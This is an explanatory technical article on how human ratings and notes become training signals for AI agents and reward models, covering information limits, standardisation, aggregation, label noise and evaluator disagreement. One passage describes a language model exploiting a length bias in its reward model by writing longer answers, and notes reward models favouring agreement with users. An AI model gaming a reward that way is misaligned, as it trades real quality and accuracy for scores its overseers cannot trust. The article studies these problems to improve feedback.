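# Signal fidelity in human feedback to AI agents: how scores and notes are converted, and what vague or inconsistent input costs

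## How an evaluator's judgement becomes an agent's input

Companies that build AI systems depend on people to judge what those systems produce. These evaluators include paid raters, experts in a field, and many ordinary users who press a thumb button under an answer. Developers use their judgements to train language models, which generate text, and to correct agents, which are AI systems that take actions or revise their work over several steps. Software must first convert each judgement into a number, a label, a stored rule or a passage of text, and each conversion can lose some of what the evaluator meant. Signal fidelity is how much of that meaning reaches the agent or the training process.

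*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 141 papers, describes the process as a measurement followed by a translation. The measurement m is whatever the interface records, such as a button press, a slider position or a typed remark. A translation algorithm φ then gives φ(m) = (T, r), where T is the piece of behaviour being judged and r is a feedback value. A button press may need no translation. For a remark, the survey's simplest example is a sentiment classifier, which sorts text by tone and returns −1, 0 or +1. The classifier discards everything in the remark except its tone. The translation can also get T wrong, for example by attaching a complaint about one sentence to a whole conversation.

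### One review, five steps

In an invented example, an online shop uses an agent to answer customers. A customer in Lyon asks how long she has to return a coat, and the agent replies politely and clearly that she has 7 days. The shop gives EU customers 14 days. An evaluator on the support team scores the answer 3 out of 5 and writes, "The refund period is wrong for EU customers."

The evaluator forms a judgement and expresses it. Software then normalises it (rewrites varied feedback in one common form) and aggregates it (combines it with other people's judgements). Finally, a model or an agent uses the result.

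An evaluator's judgement can go wrong before she types a word. *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* lists some of the causes, including being in a hurry, misreading the text, attending to a different aspect of quality each time, and lacking the context for a definite score. If the shop's review screen had hidden the customer's country, our evaluator would have had no reason to object to 7 days. The same paper warns that close studies of rating protocols have repeatedly found errors caused by the protocols themselves, which people tend to blame on the evaluators.

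Timing matters for some kinds of judgement. In *Agent-in-the-Loop*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had human support staff at Airbnb (the "agents" of the title) review an AI system's suggested replies. The researchers compared reviews written during the conversation with reviews written afterwards, on about 2,000 cases. When staff reported missing knowledge on the spot, checkers agreed with 76.5% of the reports, against 63.9% for delayed ones. The delay made almost no difference for preferences between two replies, probably because an overall preference is easier to recall than the exact policy page that was missing.

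### What fits into a score

The form on the screen limits what the evaluator can express. If the shop offers only stars, the evaluator can't include the sentence about refunds. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) compares feedback formats. A choice between two outputs doesn't measure precisely how strong the preference is. A numerical score measures this better but varies more between evaluators, while language conveys the most but is imprecise and hard to turn into a reward. Developers know the trade-off but often choose the simple format because, as *Bridging the Gap* (2023) notes, it is easier to collect and use.

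Information theory puts a ceiling on each format. One bit is the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely, and a choice among n options carries at most log₂(n) bits. A five-point score therefore carries at most log₂(5) = 2.32 bits and a thumb at most 1. The thumb reaches its maximum only if up and down are equally common. If 90% of thumbs are up, the average falls to

−0.9 × log₂(0.9) − 0.1 × log₂(0.1) = 0.47 bits.

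Most of the information then comes from the rare thumbs down, which carries 3.32 bits, while a thumbs up carries 0.15. Skew of this kind is normal. Metz and colleagues cite evidence that people give more positive than negative ratings. Skew also affects star ratings. If half of all scores are 5, 30% are 4, 10% are 3 and the rest are split equally between 2 and 1, a score carries 1.79 bits on average. Lee, Boen and Finn (2025) note in *Feedback Descent* that when an evaluator marks the better of two responses to one prompt, the resulting preference label conveys at most one bit and doesn't explain why that response is better.

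These figures are upper limits, and a distracted evaluator's 3 will carry less information. A count of bits also includes distinctions that nobody needs. Suppose the shop's policy documents contain 200 facts that the agent could get wrong. Identifying one of them takes log₂(200) = 7.64 bits, more than three five-point scores could hold even in theory. The evaluator identified the refund period in eight words, but in practice no number of overall scores for this one answer would have identified it.

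### Normalising

The shop's dashboard might turn every score below 4 into "needs work". If all five scores were equally common, this would cut the most information a score could carry from 2.32 bits to 0.97, since a 1 and a 3 would get the same label. Another program might read the note and file it under "accuracy", which keeps the kind of fault but drops the refund period and the mention of the EU.

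Categories lose detail, but when evaluators apply them directly, they can make judgements more consistent, meaning that the same output gets the same judgement from different evaluators or from one evaluator at different times. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), workers marked three kinds of error: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text; incorrect or unverifiable facts; and missing information. On 300 examples that two workers each annotated, they agreed more often about these errors than about which of two answers was better. The paper attributes this to the more concrete definitions.

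Numerical scores need different treatment because people use the same scale differently. *ELQA* (2022), which compares answers to questions about English, gives the usual reason for correcting scores, which is that one rater may be more generous than another even when both rank the answers alike. Standardising corrects for this by subtracting the evaluator's mean from each score, then dividing by the standard deviation of that evaluator's scores. The result measures how far the output was above or below the evaluator's own average.

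This can erase real differences in quality, which are what the shop wants to know about. Suppose evaluator A happens to receive three weak answers and scores them 1, 2 and 3, while evaluator B receives three strong ones and scores them 3, 4 and 5. A's mean is 2 and B's is 4. The standard deviation is √(2/3) = 0.816 for both, so both sets of scores become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. A's best answer and B's worst both earned a 3, but B's now stands 2.45 standard deviations below A's.

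Standardising scores is right when evaluators differ in harshness but the outputs they see do not differ in quality. If A and B had scored the same three answers, the two-point gap between them would have reflected only harshness, and removing it would have lost no information about quality. *ELQA* came close to this because each rater saw five answers to a question together, one from each source under comparison. When evaluators see different batches, a set of outputs that they all score helps to distinguish a harsh evaluator from a weak batch. The organisers of WMT, a yearly machine-translation competition, collected such a set in 2022.

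Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, ran simulations based on real WMT scores and found that including unusually good or bad systems could change how the other systems ranked. This is probably because an evaluator whose batch includes a very bad system has a lower mean score, so the other systems in the batch look better relative to that mean.

Standardising also assumes that all raters can be trusted equally, as *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) explains. In that paper, expert raters mark errors in translations, and standardising keeps harsh raters from dominating the average. But a rater who marks more errors may be finding more of the real ones, in which case standardising discards the benefit of her diligence.

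### Aggregating

If one evaluator scores an answer 1 and another scores it 5, the average is 3, the same as if both had scored it 3. In the shop's case, one might give a 1 because a wrong refund period could cost the customer her money, and the other a 5 because the reply was kind and easy to read, so neither thinks the answer is middling. The standard deviation would distinguish these scores from two 3s (it is 2 for the first pair and 0 for the second), if someone stores it.

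Even well-prepared evaluators can disagree widely. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), 15 Korean speakers scored model answers from 1 to 5 after half an hour of training. They had a reference answer worth 5 and a rubric, a list of written criteria that a good answer must meet. The two people who scored an answer still differed by more than two points 17.1% of the time. The only such pairs are 1 and 4, 2 and 5, and 1 and 5, which average 2.5, 3.5 and 3, so a plain average would put all these disputed answers near the middle.

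Software can aggregate written notes as well. *NLPG* (2026) describes an agent that learns from corrections generated by programs rather than people. The system groups corrections by the route through the agent, the type of failure and a normalised wording, then picks one representative for each group. This is sensible because a correction from a single run may reflect an accident of that run. With human notes, what the agent learned would depend heavily on which note was picked. Six evaluators might report the refund error and only two of them add "for EU customers". If the shop keeps one of the other four notes, the agent may change the period for every customer.

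### Using the result

What the agent can do about the coat depends on which version of the review reaches it.

| What the agent receives | What it could change |
|---|---|
| 3 | Anything: tone, length, facts. It can only try variations and wait for new scores. |
| "Needs work" | The same, without knowing whether the answer was poor or merely middling. |
| "Accuracy" | The facts. It can recheck every claim in the answer and leave the tone alone. |
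| The full note | One claim, for one group of customers, once it has looked up the right period. |

The note in the last row shows where the error is but leaves out the correct figure, so an agent with an outdated policy document would find 7 days there and repeat the mistake. Databricks' software guide *Collect feedback and build datasets* uses "feedback" for a judgement of the actual output and "expectation" for a statement of the correct one.

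Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, calculate how much such differences can matter. In their example, a learner must find a hidden sequence of L correct steps, with S possibilities for each step. They measure the difficulty under each kind of feedback as, roughly, the longest series of attempts in which each attempt can still reveal something that feedback on the earlier ones left open. This difficulty grows as S to the power L if the learner hears only whether the whole sequence is right, as S × L if it hears where the first mistake is, and as L if the first mistake is corrected. It is constant if the learner is shown the full answer. For ten steps with four possibilities each, this gives about a million, 40, 10 and 1, which are orders of growth rather than exact counts of attempts.

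The evaluator's note resembles the feedback that locates the mistake, and her score of 3 is closer to a bare verdict on the work as a whole. The comparison is limited because the proof concerns a stylised puzzle and assumes that the feedback is unbiased and that the learner can interpret it. A confident note about the wrong policy would violate the assumption that feedback is unbiased.

Feedback can act on the model's weights, the current prompt or stored memory. Changing the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, alters the model's behaviour in every later conversation, but it usually takes many judgements and a new round of training. A note in the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers, works at once and in the evaluator's own words, but it does not affect the next conversation unless someone rewrites the standing instructions. OpenAI's *Prompt optimizer* rewrites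 these from Good/Bad ratings, custom labels and written critiques, and its documentation recommends supplying a rating together with specific critiques. (OpenAI plans to shut down the version that draws on stored datasets on 30 November 2026.) Memory is kept outside the model, and software copies relevant entries into later prompts, so a correction can last without retraining. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with fixed weights kept verdicts and after-the-fact corrections in such a memory. Using the model Mistral Large, the agent succeeded on single attempts 2.6 times as often as a version that could only look things up in a fixed set of documents.

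Numbers are hardest to avoid when developers use feedback to change a model's weights. Training works by calculating how a small change in each weight would raise or lower some quantity, and, as Lee and colleagues point out, free text does not supply one directly. Developers therefore often train a reward model, a second model that learns from human judgements to give new outputs a numerical score. They commonly fit it to preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer one output to the other. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of these methods, finds that single numbers are the most common form of reward because they are simple and suit the training algorithms. Developers can instead use a judge model, a language model that evaluates outputs in place of a person, often against a rubric.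 The shop could preserve most of the evaluator's note by adding the criterion "States the refund period that applies in the customer's country" to that rubric.

In the Airbnb trial, whether staff adopted a reply in their work seems to have carried information about its sources that their preference alone did not. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model only on replies that staff had marked as better or significantly better, its helpfulness score rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but its score for citing the right documents fell from 0.123 to 0.109. When they kept only the preferred replies that staff had also adopted, helpfulness was 0.718 and citation was 0.137, both higher than at the start.

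Storing feedback in memory can preserve the evaluator's words, but it also involves conversions. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026), a judge model first discards feedback it classifies as uninformative, and the agent then stores the rest as short notes, kept strictly separate for each user. A score of 3 without a note gives this filter little to keep. Separate storage suits personal taste, but it would not suit the refund correction, which every EU customer needs. *MindMemOS* (2026), a memory system that turns users' corrections into changes to stored entries, leaves out corrections that matter only for the current task. The design is meant to avoid both discarding useful corrections and turning passing remarks into permanent rules.

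### Four causes of failure

An agent can receive an uninformative 3 for several different reasons. The input may be vague, as when the evaluator noticed the refund period but wrote only "not great". Her scoring may be randomly inconsistent, so that she gives the same answer a 3 on Monday and a 4 on Friday without changing her mind. She and a colleague may really disagree, because they consistently weigh accuracy and kindness differently. Or information may be lost in conversion, as when she writes a full note and the software passes on only the number.

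More evaluators help with random inconsistency. If one person's scores scatter around her settled view with a standard deviation of 1, the average of n independent scores scatters with a standard deviation of 1/√n, so four scores halve the error and sixteen quarter it. This requires independent errors. Averaging more people's scores doesn't remove the error caused by a confusing instruction, because the instruction shifts everyone's scores in the same direction.

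Adding evaluators does not make vague input more specific. If a hundred evaluators write "not great", their agreement is strong evidence that the answer is not great, but the agent still cannot tell which sentence to change. A larger group might include someone who names the refund period, but the help would come from the specificity of her note, meaning how precisely it gives the fault, its place and its remedy, and averaging over the group would lose that detail. Extra evaluators do not repair a conversion either, because the software cuts down every note in the same way.

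When people really disagree, asking more of them gives a better estimate of how many hold each view, but it does not bring the views together. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement caused by inattention, unclear guidelines or mistakes as noise that developers should fix, and disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experience as signal that they should record.

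It can be hard to tell from labels alone whether evaluators really disagree or one of them made a mistake. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) filters out the easy cases, which are labels that contradict themselves, as when an evaluator prefers one response but gives it the lower quality grade. It keeps cases where two people agree on which response is better but one rates the other response "normal" and the second rates it "bad". *NUTMEG* (Ivey, 2025) also uses evaluators' backgrounds, in a statistical model that keeps consistent differences between groups and removes labels that look like noise. On synthetic data, the model recovered the true labels better than traditional aggregation did. However, it needs background information, which a company that collects anonymous thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings will not have.

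A developer can often find the cause with simple checks. Asking an evaluator to score the same answer again some weeks later measures her inconsistency. When two evaluators give the same answer a 1 and a 5, asking them to explain their scores will usually show whether one of them misread it or they want different things. To tell whether the input was vague or lost information in conversion, someone has to compare what the evaluator typed with what the agent received.

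A gap between those two texts need not be harmful. Zhao and colleagues used a language model to filter out staff reviews that seemed inconsistent or unreliable. The filter removed 34.5% of the training examples for the model that writes replies and 14.3% of those for document search. With the filter on, the share of relevant documents that the search found rose from 0.670 to 0.708, and citation scores from 0.112 to 0.131. Helpfulness and correctness did not change measurably.

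## Choosing the better of two answers: label noise in reward models

The shop could show its evaluators two replies to the customer in Lyon and ask which is better, a simpler question than how good one reply is. OpenAI collected judgements of this kind to train InstructGPT, a 2022 version of GPT-3 that followed instructions more reliably. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. About 40 contractors ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt, and software split each ranking into preference pairs, so four answers gave 6 pairs and nine gave 36.

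Pairs taken from the same ranking are less informative than their number suggests, because they all come from one person's reading of one prompt. When the researchers shuffled them in with pairs from other rankings as if they were separate judgements, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data: it learned quirks of the training data that did not hold for new answers. Processing each ranking's pairs together solved the problem.

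### From pairs to rewards

In symbols, with r for the reward model's score, the Bradley-Terry model is:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

When the two answers have equal rewards, evaluators choose each one half the time. They choose A 73% of the time when its reward is higher by 1, and 95% of the time when it is higher by 3. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average of −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). This penalty is close to zero when the chosen answer has a much higher reward, and large when the rejected answer does.

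The formula assumes that evaluators often pick the worse of two similar answers but seldom pick the worse of two very different ones, so the share who prefer one answer determines the gap between the two scores. If 75% of evaluators prefer A to B, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10. But if the developer replaces their votes with a single majority label, the penalty for that pair keeps falling as the gap grows, so the pair itself sets no limit on how far training can raise A's score above B's.

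OpenAI then trained the language model against the reward. The model wrote an answer to a prompt, the reward model scored it, and a learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The core of what PPO maximised was

r(answer) − β × log(p_new(answer)/p_start(answer)),

where p_start is the probability of the answer before this stage of training and p_new is its probability now. The second term, known as a KL penalty, keeps the model from drifting too far in pursuit of answers that the reward model overrates. If training reached the exact optimum, the odds of the model giving A rather than B would be the starting odds times e^((r(A) − r(B))/β). An error in the reward gap therefore changes how often users see each answer.

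### What 72.6% agreement implies

Ouyang and colleagues report that the evaluators who labelled the training data agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. To estimate how many labels were wrong, suppose that each pair has one right answer and that every evaluator independently picks the wrong one at rate e. Two evaluators agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = (1 − e)² + e².

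Setting this to 0.726 gives e = 0.164, or about one wrong label in six. A separate group of evaluators, who produced none of the training data, agreed 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time, which gives e = 0.13. OpenAI had screened the training group with a test but not the other group, so passing a test evidently did not guarantee higher agreement.

The assumption that each pair has one right answer often fails. Suppose instead that evaluators never make mistakes, but their tastes split them evenly on 54.8% of the pairs. Two evaluators picked at random would agree on all the other pairs and on half of the split ones, so their agreement rate would again be 72.6%.

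Which story is true matters a great deal when a developer reads a reward model's accuracy. OpenAI's reward models predicted the choices of the evaluators they had learned from 72.4% of the time. If 16.4% of labels were errors, a perfect reward model would match about 84% of them, and OpenAI's models still had far to go. If evenly divided tastes explained the disagreement, even a perfect model would match only 72.6%, and OpenAI's models had almost nothing left to learn. (On evaluators whose labels they had not learned from, their accuracy was 69.6%.)

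It is also doubtful that the evaluators' errors are independent. If neither of the shop's evaluators knows the EU refund period, both may choose a warm reply that says 7 days over a curt one that correctly says 14. Their agreement then makes the labels look more accurate than they are.

### Random flips and shared biases

Random label errors shrink the gap between the rewards a model learns for two answers. Suppose evaluators would choose the better answer with probability p > 0.5, but carelessness reverses 15% of their labels at random. The better answer then gets a share 0.85p + 0.15(1 − p) = 0.15 + 0.7p of the labels, and the reward model fits the gap to this share, which is lower than p.

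| True gap | Better answer wins, no flips | Better answer wins, 15% flipped | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 66.2% | 0.67 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 76.7% | 1.19 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 81.7% | 1.49 |
| No limit | 100% | 85% | ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73 |

The reward model still ranks the two answers correctly, because the better answer wins more than half the labels. But the flips compress large gaps more than small ones. If the true gap is 3, β is 1, and the language model starts out equally likely to give either answer, then at the optimum it would give the worse answer 4.7% of the time under the true rewards and 18.3% of the time under the learned ones. Halving β would bring the large gap back to about 3, but it would also stretch a true gap of 1, which the reward model learned as 0.67, to 1.34.

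The ceiling of 1.73 applies to answers that evaluators compare directly. If A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 2, the learned gaps of 0.67 and 1.19 add up to 1.86, but a direct comparison of A with C gives a gap of 1.49. No single set of rewards fits all three comparisons, so training produces a compromise between them.

Flips also increase the number of labels needed to detect a slight preference. They multiply each preference's distance from 50% by 0.7, so reaching the same confidence takes about twice as many labels (1/0.7² ≈ 2).

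Systematic errors are worse than random flips because they can reverse the order of two answers. Suppose the short reply with the right refund period is truly better by 1, but evaluators respond to the length and warmth of the other reply as if these were worth 1.5. They then choose the wrong reply with probability sigmoid(0.5), or 62%, and the reward model learns a gap of 0.5 in that reply's favour. Collecting more labels only makes this result more certain. Training against the reward adds to the problem because a bonus for length, unlike random flips, is a pattern the language model can exploit on every prompt by writing longer answers.

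*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, notes that reward models often give too much weight to length and to agreement with the user, and too little to factual correctness. It proposes adding to the Bradley-Terry model an estimate of how well an evaluator's choice is likely to match what she really values, given what she knows. In a test where evaluators were likely to be unreliable, this method gave factuality more weight than existing methods did.

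### What noise does to the trained system

For *The Human Factor* (2024), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Páez Franco tested the effect of flipped labels in three simulated control tasks: swinging a pendulum upright, landing a spacecraft and making a two-legged robot walk. A program compared short stretches of behaviour according to each task's true reward. Páez Franco reversed its preferences with a probability of 0, 25, 40, 50, 75 or 100%, trained a reward model on the result, and used that model to train a controller.

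Flipping 25% of labels made the controllers significantly worse in the landing and walking tasks (p = 0.0001). In the pendulum task, it made no significant difference when the system selected the comparisons on which its three reward models differed most (p = 0.476), but it did when the system selected comparisons at random. Flipping 40% or more lowered performance in every task.

In theory, a flip rate below 50% doesn't change which of two behaviours ranks higher. The early damage therefore probably occurred because hardware limits left Páez Franco with too few comparisons to average out the errors. Because the flips can affect any pair at random, they resemble carelessness more than the conflicting preferences the thesis says they represent. The exact thresholds may not hold for language models, since the thesis used simulated evaluators and three runs per setting.

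In an older study, *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined how a related fault affects a chatbot. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the whole procedure of learning a reward from people and training against it. They tested whether reward models can detect small changes in a question that call for a different answer. One example pairs a question about what RAM stands for in computing with the same question about ROM. For the RAM question, a sound reward model should score "Random Access Memory" above "Read-Only Memory".

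The researchers' reward models, built on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, chose the right answer in 53.6% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers, voting in groups of three on 100 examples, got 82.8%. The same kind of reward model scored 75.6% on ordinary test pairs, so a standard accuracy check would not have revealed the problem.

Shen and colleagues then trained two chatbots on questions from the website Stack Exchange. One learned from a standard reward model and the other from a more consistent one, which had been trained on near-identical questions. Human evaluators compared the chatbots' answers to 500 questions. They preferred the chatbot with the more consistent reward model 42.2% of the time and the other 31.1% of the time, and were unsure about the rest. The chatbot with the more consistent reward model scored 57.8% for usefulness, compared with 50.9% for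 the other, but the two scored about the same for relevance and factuality.

The study is good evidence that faults in a reward model carry over to the system trained with it. It is weaker evidence about evaluators, because it measured the inconsistency of reward models and did not vary the quality of the human labels. The better reward model had also learned from a different kind of example, which may have helped in ways other than making it more consistent.

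### Why evaluators diverge

The calculation with random flips would describe disagreement well if most of it came from carelessness. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual votes behind two public datasets. In MultiPref, four evaluators compared each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five evaluators scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred preferences from the differences, although people's scores can conflict with their direct choices. After setting aside cases where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference, the researchers found that evaluators favoured opposite answers in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

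The researchers sorted the causes of disagreement by hand, first for 100 pairs from each dataset on which annotators disagreed, then for 50 new pairs from each to check their own agreement. A pair could have several causes. The most common was length, which played a part in 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. Format played a part in 20% and 32%, and prompts with more than one reasonable reading in 20% and 22%. Factual errors and broken outputs, where one might expect a single right answer, appeared in only 14% and 24%. The percentages are rough, because three researchers made these judgements and their agreement was moderate, but they are still strong evidence against the idea that disagreement is mostly noise.

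Zhang and colleagues next checked whether reward models could tell divided pairs from pairs on which people agreed. If a small reward gap indicated disagreement, the gap should be smaller on the divided pairs. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen divided pair as more divided than a randomly chosen agreed one. Guessing would score 0.5, and reward models that gave each answer a single number scored between 0.400 and 0.494. Training on every vote instead of the majority label did not help.

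Even in a perfectly fitted Bradley-Terry model, a gap of zero between two answers' rewards can mean either that raters generally agree the answers are equally good or that they are evenly split over which is better. An average score of 3 is ambiguous in the same way. A developer might want to ignore the pair if raters agree and offer users a choice if they are split.

### More evaluators, or better ones

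If each evaluator errs independently 16.4% of the time, a majority vote of three is wrong 7.2% of the time and a vote of five 3.4%. But three votes on one pair take as much work as one vote on each of three pairs, and a reward model can also average out errors across similar pairs. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* found that, in human comparisons of translation systems, rating n documents once each gave more stable results than rating n/2 documents twice each.

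A 2026 study by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology suggests that the best way to divide a labelling budget between items and evaluators per item depends on what the developer wants to measure. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*, the researchers built a simulator from five real datasets on toxicity, chatbot safety and offensiveness. They used it to generate ratings for two models, one worse than the other by a controlled amount, and tried thousands of ways to divide the budget. Many items with a few evaluators each worked best for checking a model against the majority verdict. Capturing the spread of opinion called for fewer items with more evaluators each, generally over ten, while common practice is three to five. About 1,000 ratings in total could be enough if the budget was divided well.

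Even ten may be too few if each person's habits affect all their ratings. A harsh evaluator who rates 50 items pushes all 50 ratings in the same direction, so they contain less independent information than 50 ratings from 50 people. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for these habits, and on one measure the best number of evaluators per item rose from 40 to 100 for DICES, a chatbot-safety dataset, and from 9 to 20 for a toxicity dataset. Both of these 2026 studies cover test sets for comparing models, so their numbers don't apply directly to training reward models, where each pair matters less on its own.

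A developer could instead hire better evaluators. For *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, researchers recruited native English speakers with degrees and near-perfect approval ratings. They gave 50 of them ten pairs in which one answer was obviously better, and hired 16 who got at least nine right. Even so, the average agreement between one evaluator and the others ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across task types. Such screening removes people who don't pay attention, but it can't resolve disagreements between attentive people.

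Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for evaluators who contradict themselves in two datasets where the same person had scored identical or very similar material. They counted a difference of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale as inconsistent. In PRISM, a collection of rated conversations with chatbots, 136 of 683 comparisons were inconsistent. One evaluator gave the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a chatbot's greeting, scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers argue that such a person has no preference about the greeting and gives a number because the form requires one.

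Their other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are, on a scale from 0 to 100. The more consistent half of the evaluators rated prompts 13.2 points higher on average than the rest. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent evaluators, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. If inconsistency were symmetrical noise, removing it would not have shifted the average so far in one direction.

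That figure shows that the choice of evaluators matters, but not that the new verdicts are better. Someone who rates nearly every prompt 100 is both severe and perfectly consistent, so the scale itself could explain part of the link between severity and consistency. The measure of inconsistency is also rough. PluriHarms had only seven pairs of similar prompts, and four of those pairs differed in meaning, so a 15-point gap between their ratings could be correct. On the three pairs with the same meaning, an evaluator's two ratings still differed by more than 15 points 29.2% of the time.

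Evaluators' demographics, ideology and psychological traits explained little of their inconsistency, so a company can't identify inconsistent evaluators from their profiles and would have to repeat some items to find them. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether removing these evaluators produces a better reward model.

### Dropping doubtful pairs

Keeping the evaluators and discarding the doubtful pairs is cheaper. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* that most datasets have one label per pair. Training therefore gives the same weight to an answer that 55% of people would prefer and one that 95% would prefer. Measuring the true percentage for every pair would cost too much, because estimating a preference near 50% to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence takes 97 labels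 (1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5/0.1², rounded up).

As a shortcut, Lin and colleagues train a first reward model on all the data, then discard the pairs whose two answers it scores similarly. To check this method, they had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs 12 times each. Among the 20% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, GPT-4 gave the same verdict all 12 times in under 40% of cases, and its verdicts matched fewer than half of the human labels. Among the 20% with the largest gaps, it was unanimous in over 50% of cases and matched 83% of the labels. They report that reward models trained on the filtered data were better calibrated, and that the language models trained against them also improved, despite the smaller dataset.

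The filter depends on a reward model that was trained on the same flawed labels. If evaluators favour long answers, pairs that differ greatly in length will have large gaps and pass. Since the filter uses only the size of the gap, it also keeps pairs that were labelled the wrong way round, which may explain some of the 17% mismatch in the top group. It also removes close comparisons, which the reward models of Shen and colleagues handled badly. For the shop, two polite replies that differ only in the refund period might be among the first pairs removed.

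### Weighting evaluators by reliability

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, keep most pairs but trust some evaluators more than others. Their method, RGPO, assumes that every pair has a hidden true preference, either A, B or a tie. It uses its current estimate of the true preferences to calculate how often each evaluator says A, B or tie when each of these is true, then uses those rates to recalculate the probability of each true preference. It repeats both steps until the estimates settle. An evaluator's reliability is then their average rate of correct answers over the three cases.

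RGPO discards the pairs it considers ties and weights the others by how strongly reliable evaluators agree. The weight of a pair is ½(tanh(s/λ) + 1), where s is 1 minus the entropy of the vote in bits and λ is an adjustable constant. For five equally reliable evaluators and λ = 1, a 5–0 vote has s = 1 and a weight of 0.88, while a 3–2 vote has s = 0.03 and a weight of 0.51. The 3–2 pair still counts for more than half as much as the unanimous one, so disagreement reduces a pair's weight less than the description suggests.

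Huang and colleagues applied this to DPO, a method that fits the language model directly to preference pairs. DPO uses the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces the reward with β × log(p_new/p_start), so it needs no separate reward model. They also tried two related methods, using two small language models and the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets. Of 36 benchmark scores, 32 rose and 4 fell, and 15 of the rises were statistically significant. With DPO and MultiPref, Llama-3-8B's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, while Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. On HelpSteer2, plain DPO lowered Llama-3-8B's raw win rate on another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, from 31.61% before training to 28.95%. RGPO did only slightly better, at 29.40%.

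Most of the benefit came from estimating the true preferences. Without this step, Llama-3-8B's Arena-Hard score was 42.5%, lower than with plain DPO. Without the weighting, it was 45.4%. The estimation also raised the share of ties in MultiPref from 12% to 29%, so much of what RGPO does is discard pairs that divided evaluators. Discarding pairs that evaluators said they were unsure about is not equivalent, since that filter brought the score to only 45.2%.

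The estimates may not measure how reliable each person is. HelpSteer2 doesn't record who gave each score, so Huang and colleagues treated everyone who filled the first slot as one evaluator, everyone who filled the second as another, and so on. The method still helped on average. Even in MultiPref, which does identify evaluators, the lowest reliability estimates mainly belonged to people who had labelled very few pairs.

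### When the minority is consistent

The serious objection to weighting is that it can silence careful, consistent evaluators who are outnumbered. Suppose 80% of evaluators prefer short answers and 20% prefer detailed ones. Half the pairs of answers differ only in length, and the other half differ only in accuracy. On both kinds of pair, every evaluator chooses the answer with the length they prefer or the accurate answer, respectively, 90% of the time.

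A method that estimates a single true preference will normally rate short answers as better. Members of the minority then match the method's estimate on 90% of the pairs about accuracy but only 10% of the pairs about length, which averages to a reliability of 0.5. In a simplified version with two possible labels and one error rate per person, the method weights each vote by ln(q/(1 − q)), where q is reliability, so the majority's votes get a weight of 2.20 and the minority's get 0. The minority's votes on accuracy are therefore ignored too, even though its members judge accuracy as well as everyone else.

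Huang and colleagues write that the hidden preference is a statistical device and does not imply that a pair has one objectively correct answer. But RGPO still measures people by how well they match it. Their two benchmarks would not show the harm, because both use a judge model to pick the winner. When Zhang and colleagues tested the Arena-Hard judge instructions on MultiPref, the judge named a winner about as often when people were divided (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%).

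Repeating items treats the minority more fairly, because it compares each person's answers only with their own. Someone who always prefers detail passes, while someone who scores the same greeting 10 and then 100 fails. But as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, repetition doesn't reveal when evaluators interpret the instructions differently. If one takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another takes it to mean "comforting", both will pass even though they are answering different questions. The developer should then rewrite the instructions before concluding that the evaluators' values differ.

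Zhang and colleagues suggest training the reward model to predict disagreement by giving each answer a mean reward and a variance, so it can represent an answer that some people love and others hate. The model learns from all the votes, including whether each preference was slight or strong. On MultiPref, it picked the preferred answer about as accurately as a standard Bradley-Terry model (66.4% against 66.3%) and was better at identifying pairs on which annotators disagreed (AUROC of 0.615 against 0.458). A related model that predicts the full spread of scores reached an AUROC of 0.648 on HelpSteer2, with slightly lower accuracy than the standard model.

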